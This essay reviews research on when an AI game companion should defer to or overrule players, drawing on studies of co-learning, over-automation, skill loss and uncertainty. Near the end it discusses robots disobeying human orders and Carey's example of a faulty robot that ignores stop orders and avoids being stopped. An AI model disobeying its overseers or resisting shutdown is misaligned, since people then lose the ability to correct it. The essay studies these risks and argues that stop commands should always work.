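In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues had people and a program sort ten pictures into up to three groups. Each picture showed a notched circle, and the circles varied in colour, size and the angle of the notch. People saw them in shades of grey, so they could judge lightness, size and angle. The program received numbers only for lightness and colour. Neither partner could sort the pictures accurately alone.

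The partners took turns proposing a name for a picture (A, B or C), which the other could accept or reject. They went through the ten pictures 20 times, for 200 proposals in all. Okumura and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a program that always accepted their proposals (in effect, always deferring), always rejected them (never deferring), or weighed them.

The weighing program first puts the picture in a category $c$ using its own evidence. It then checks how well that category fits the name the person proposed, $s^*$, and the name it currently uses, $s$. It accepts the proposal with probability

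$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(c \mid s^*)}{P(c \mid s)}\right).$$

Suppose the player's name fits the program's evidence at 0.2 and its own name fits at 0.5. Then $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so the program accepts the player's name 40% of the time. If the numbers were swapped, it would always accept.

It may seem odd to accept a worse-fitting name at all, but the player can see things that the program can't. Suppose the player's own evidence leads them to propose A for a picture 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the program's fit is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. When the program is using B, the chance that the player's next proposal switches it to A is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. When it is using A, the chance that it switches back to B is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$. Over many proposals, if nothing else changes, it uses A for

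$$\frac{0.32}{0.32+0.20} \approx 62\%$$

of the time. A program that always accepted would use A 80% of the time, simply copying the player. One that always rejected would ignore the player's evidence completely. The weighing program ends up somewhere in between, even though neither partner has shown the other what it sees.

The analysis covers 69 of the 90 people recruited, because the researchers excluded those who didn't seem, from their logs, to be properly taking part. In the table, "match" measures how closely the program's final names agree with those a statistical model would produce from both partners' evidence, with 1 for perfect agreement. Accuracy measures how closely the sorting agrees with the true groups, with 0 for the level expected by chance.

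| What the program did with proposals | People | Match with the combined evidence | Accuracy of the program's names | Accuracy of the person's groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed them | 26 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.44, then 0.49 |
| Always accepted | 20 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.39, then 0.47 |
| Always rejected | 23 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34, then 0.32 |

The program that always rejected proposals did clearly worse on the match with the combined evidence. Weighing was not significantly better than always accepting on any measure. It led in accuracy by 0.14, or about 0.6 standard deviations, but a difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a comparison of 46 people, so weighing may still be better. The differences in people's own accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

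In this game, deferring too often did little visible harm, while never deferring did a lot. That probably depends on the partners. The person's half of the evidence was useful, and a bad name could be corrected in a later round. A player with a firm misconception would be a worse partner to defer to. Okumura and colleagues also point out that a partner who rejects everything may frustrate people, so lost information may not explain all the harm from never deferring.

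The people in the experiment accepted roughly 20% of the program's names when the formula, applied to their own evidence, gave a 0% chance of accepting, and roughly 85% when it gave a 100% chance. This is mildly encouraging for game designers because it suggests that players don't simply follow whatever a partner proposes.

### A companion that plays the game for you

A character that never defers can also spoil the fun. In *What Can I Do for You*, Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026) built a virtual-reality puzzle in which players push five coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. A companion run by GPT-4 could talk and push stones too. It read the position of every object directly from the game, so it was a capable helper rather than a fellow learner.

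Twenty-four people each played four versions, in varying order:

- *Alone*, without the companion's help.
- *Commands*, in which the companion moved a stone only when the player told it to.
- *Discussion*, in which the companion proposed a plan, the player agreed to it, and they carried it out together.
- *Automatic*, in which the companion solved the whole puzzle while the player watched.

After each version, players rated their workload and answered eleven questions about the experience, on things like enjoyment, challenge and autonomy.

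| Version | Workload (0 to 20) | Experience (higher is better) | Players who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Discussion | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Automatic | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

The automatic version had the lowest workload and by far the worst experience, and it differed significantly from every other version on both. Players didn't report more frustration with it (p = .68), so watching seems to have been more dull than annoying. One player called it "more like an experience or guidance than a game".

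A moderate amount of help was more popular, but the evidence that it improved the game is mixed. Commands gave a significantly better experience than playing alone, but discussion did not (p = .117). Some players found the discussions slow, and the companion took three to five seconds to reply. The puzzle was also easy enough to solve alone, so there wasn't much to discuss. A harder puzzle and a faster, current model could well make discussion more attractive.

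Players also differed in what they preferred. Five of the nine who mostly cared about finishing tasks preferred commands, and five of the eight who played for the story preferred discussion. These groups are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues formed them from interviews afterwards, but the difference is some reason to let players choose.

Players didn't object to all automation. One wanted a companion to take over the repetitive daily tasks in Genshin Impact, a popular role-playing game. A step that starts as a puzzle can also become a chore. Working out what a lever does is the point of a Qookies level, but by the tenth lever, fetching it from the inventory is just work. Yuki could fetch the lever and let the player decide how to set it.

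The automatic version was an extreme case because players couldn't interrupt the companion or do anything themselves. The study therefore can't show how much a companion can do before the game gets worse. A companion that moved two of the five stones without asking might be fine. The researchers also didn't test what players learned.

### What players can do once the help is gone

Too much help can also leave people less able to manage alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The assistant had the solution to each problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. The group that had the assistant did worse on these and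 was less persistent.

That assistant resembles a version of Yuki that knows every solution and never defers. The real Yuki often has no solution to give, and its help made no clear difference to test scores in the Qookies study.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help in the middle of the session later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This is weaker evidence because people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more. The researchers also found that people's results while using the AI overestimated how well they did without it. A game that measures progress by finished levels would overestimate players in the same way, and might give harder levels to a player who can't do much alone.

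It helps to separate the ways in which a skill can suffer. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, discuss three of them in medical training, and they differ in how much evidence there is:

- *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of use. There is direct evidence of this among practising clinicians, though not yet from medical education.
- *Never-skilling* is failing to develop a skill because the AI did the work from the start. This is still a hypothesis in medicine, without direct evidence.
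- *Mis-skilling* is learning something wrong from the AI. In a randomised trial that they cite, misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation at all, and the students' confidence no longer matched how often they were right.

A newcomer to quantum physics has little skill to lose, so never-skilling and mis-skilling matter more for Qookies than loss of skill. Yuki could cause never-skilling by operating every lever for the player, or mis-skilling by making up a plausible but false explanation of a lever. Mis-skilling may be worse because the player will feel that they have learned something.

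Some skills can go unlearned without harm. Tsim and colleagues repeat the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread. Nobody taught them to operate without it, and they don't need to. Players likewise don't need to be good at setting levers after they finish Qookies. Yuki can take over the lever work with little harm if the player still has to think about what the levers stand for.

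### Does it help to admit uncertainty?

Instead of handing the problem back to the player, a character could give its best guess and say that it's unsure. This would be better than the hints that Yuki's language model improvises when the planner has none, but people don't always respond predictably to stated uncertainty.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as either one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

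None of the three uncertainty displays made people's final answers more accurate. People accepted about half of the wrong answers with or without a display. Shading individual words made them agree with the model more often overall (73% of the time, against 67% with no display). Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to click on a link to check an answer (about 32% did, against 56% with no display). They may have felt that seeing in detail what the model was unsure about was a good enough check.

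The scores were probably part of the problem, since language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Yuki could instead admit that it has no plan and tell the player why it is unsure: "I haven't seen this laser working, so I'm guessing."

The wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while impersonal wording like "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. First-person wording should be easy to add to a character that already talks in the first person.

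In a puzzle game, players can check a guess by trying it. If Yuki says it's guessing that the laser lights the T, the player can switch the laser on and find out. Admitting uncertainty may therefore work better in Qookies than on a medical questionnaire, provided the player acts on the admission. It works less well when Yuki explains superposition, because the player can't test the explanation in the game.

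### Questions take effort to answer

Deferring too often takes up the player's attention. In the robot test by Hoque and colleagues, people whose robots called for help most often also got the least done in their own card game, though badly timed calls may explain part of this.

How a player has to answer also matters. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of a game about organising a campus festival. In one, players typed freely to characters run by a language model, while in the other they picked from ready-made lines and got scripted replies.

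Typing gave players a stronger sense of autonomy, but it also took more mental effort, mainly because they had to put their thoughts into words and didn't know what the character would reply. Players who typed also trusted the characters less and found the game harder to use. Overall enjoyment didn't differ significantly (p = .195). When asked which of seven activities suited free conversation least, the typing group most often named the one where they worked with a character to place boxes. Many of them said a few simple instructions would have been enough.

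The two versions differed in both how players answered and how the characters replied, so we can't tell from the study how much of the burden came from typing. But the complaint about the boxes applies quite well to levers. If Yuki needs to know which slot to use, the player should be able to tap the slot. Typing makes more sense when the player has to explain something in words, as when Yuki asks why the quantum lever lit the letter, because that effort might teach them something.

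### When a question makes people check less

People may become less careful after a character has asked them something. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person got broke one of the stated requirements. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the recommended one would take two weeks to arrive.

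| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers that people accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they accepted more of its mistakes. They accepted 60% of wrong answers on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% on other topics.

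Some of this is reasonable. The questions let the assistant tailor its answers, so people had less reason to ask for changes, including changes to the parts that were wrong. No group got equally well-tailored answers without being asked questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the tailoring. The shorter reading times do suggest that people checked less carefully, whatever the reason.

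Asking isn't always safe. If Yuki asks, "Shall we do the B or the T first?" and then proposes a plan, the player may assume Yuki has understood the whole puzzle. From the answer, Yuki learns what the player wants, but not whether the lever works the way Yuki thinks. Yuki could follow the question with a prediction the player can check, such as "I think this lever lights the T. Do you agree?"

### Left alone, or put off asking

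Deferring too often does the most damage early in the game, when Yuki knows least and players are deciding whether it's worth asking. Suppose Yuki has a plan for only 40% of the requests players make in the first level. Then 60% of players get nothing from their first request, and if the requests are independent, 36% get nothing from their first two. Some of them will stop asking. Wermann and colleagues suggested a bad first experience as one reason for the low use of Yuki.

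Yuki keeps learning by watching these players, so it may soon be able to help them, but they won't find out if they never ask again. When it can help with something new, it could tell them once: "I saw how you did that lever. I can do the next one if you like." The offer takes a few seconds to hear and leaves the decision to the player.

When the character defers to a player who is stuck, the player gets nothing new to work with. Suppose each attempt takes half a minute and has a 10% chance of success. The player will need ten attempts on average, or five minutes. Some struggle is useful, but ten blind guesses probably aren't, and they would take up a fifth of a 25-minute session like the ones in the Qookies study.

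A game could give the player a limited number of attempts, as Chan and Baskin did for their companion, and then suggest an experiment or demonstrate one step. This would limit how long the character defers, which the basic rule for deferring doesn't do.

### Getting your own mistake back as advice

A character can also defer too much to the player about what is true. In the full design of Qookies, the software passes on what the player says about the game as if Yuki had observed it. Suppose a player wrongly tells Yuki that a lever has to be off to light its letter, and Yuki stores this. Two puzzles later, the player has doubts and asks for a hint, and Yuki says, "Try switching the lever off."

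The player now seems to have a second opinion, but it's their own opinion coming back. Suppose they were 60% sure, and think Yuki is right about levers 80% of the time. If they treat the hint as independent evidence, they should now be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 86\%$$

sure, although neither partner has learned anything new. A partner who never learns from the player can't do this, so the risk comes with co-learning.

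The simplest remedy is to record the source of each piece of information. Yuki could then say, "You told me it should be off, but I haven't seen that myself." The player would know that the hint only repeats their own claim, and might decide to test it.

The game can then correct them both, because the letter will stay dark while the lever is off. Nobody told the partners in the naming game which groups were right, so the best they could do was weigh each other's proposals. In Qookies, if Yuki can ask the player to pull the lever, it doesn't need to toss a weighted coin to decide whether to believe them.

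This doesn't help when the player gets the right result for the wrong reason. Yuki could accept the belief that quantum levers flicker and repeat it for the rest of the game. Claims about *why* something works therefore need to be checked against the physics the developers wrote into the level, not just against what the levers do.

### Should the character ever overrule the player?

If players can be wrong, a character that always does as they say will share their failures. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, made this argument formally, for a robot that takes orders from a person. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot doesn't know what they want and has to infer it from the orders. The better an action is for the person, the likelier they are to order it:

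$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone they are. When $\beta$ is close to zero, they always give the best order, and when it is very large, they give orders almost at random.

Suppose a person chooses between an action worth 1 to them and one worth 0, with $\beta = 1$. They give the right order with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$, so a robot that always obeys is right 73% of the time. If the person has faced the same choice nine times, a robot can do better by following the majority of their nine orders, even when that means disobeying the latest one. It will be right about 93% of the time.

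Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, choosing the best action given everything it has seen, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It can do better only if it sometimes disobeys. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more from disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what the person wants.

This argument works better for slips than for misconceptions, because the majority of nine orders is a good guide if the mistakes are random. But a player who thinks that levers have to be off will give the same wrong order nine times, and a robot built on this model would conclude that the player *likes* levers to be off. To avoid this, Yuki would need to model what the player believes as well as what they want.

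The robot's model of the person may also leave out some features that the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Giving it extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. Suppose Yuki's software assumes that players care only about finishing quickly, and a player says "leave that lever" because they want to work it out alone. The software can't represent this wish, so Yuki would treat the order as a mistake and pull the lever.

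As a remedy, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order at first (ten in the simulation) while it checks whether its model could have produced orders like these. If it often couldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and just as well when none were missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

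The debate began with *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which asks whether a robot would let people switch it off. It finds that a robot that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person who reaches for the switch is giving it information. This holds as long as the person isn't too irrational.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that these results depend on a correct model, and that people need an off switch most when the model is wrong. In one of his examples, a programming error gives the robot a 10% chance of having a harmful goal. Half of the time that it does, it takes an action that costs 50 points and ignores any order to stop. This happens in 5% of cases, and the most that anyone can gain in the rest is 2 points, so the average result is at best

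$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6.$$

Adding a stop order doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. If the stop order always works, whatever the robot has concluded, the person can reach an average of 0.9. (Carey adds that a faulty robot may still look for ways to avoid the situations in which it can be stopped.)

Little is at stake when Yuki pulls the wrong lever, but the same division makes sense. "Stop" and "leave that to me" should work every time, and the planner should have no control over them. For everything else, Yuki can obey and still disagree: "I'll switch it off, but I think the letter will go dark." The player still decides, but hears what Yuki expects, and a moment later they both see who was right. In most puzzle games this seems better than obeying silently or overruling the player.

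### What to look for in the play logs

Developers can look for many of these problems in a game's logs if the logs record each request, whether the planner found a plan, and what the player did next. Most signs have more than one possible explanation. A player who never asks for help may find Yuki useless or may just be enjoying the puzzles, so it's worth asking a few players before changing anything.

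The adjustments below are suggestions that follow from the evidence above, and nobody seems to have tested them as a set. (A lower threshold means that Yuki defers more often.)

| What the logs show | Likely problem | What to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Players finish levels quickly with Yuki but fail similar ones alone | Yuki does too much | Lower the threshold for new kinds of puzzle, and leave the deciding step to the player |
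| Players follow hints that don't work, one after another | Yuki is bluffing | Have Yuki say when the planner found nothing, and hand the problem back |
| Yuki's plans keep failing with one kind of object | Yuki is overconfident about that object | Lower the threshold for that object only |
| Players undo Yuki's moves or tell it to stop | Yuki has misunderstood what they want | Obey for a while, and ask about the goal before acting again |
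| Players ask once or twice, get nothing, and never ask again | Yuki defers too often early on | Give partial help in the first level, and announce when Yuki has learned something |
| Players try many things at random after Yuki hands over, or quit | They are stuck too | After a few failures, suggest an experiment or demonstrate one step |
| Players dismiss questions or give one-word answers | Yuki asks too much, or at bad moments | Raise the threshold for small matters, wait for a pause, and let players answer with a tap |
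| Players approve plans almost at once after answering a question | The question has made them less careful | Have Yuki state a prediction that the player can check |
| Yuki makes the same mistake that the player made earlier | Yuki has copied the player | Record who supplied each rule, and test it before using it in a hint |
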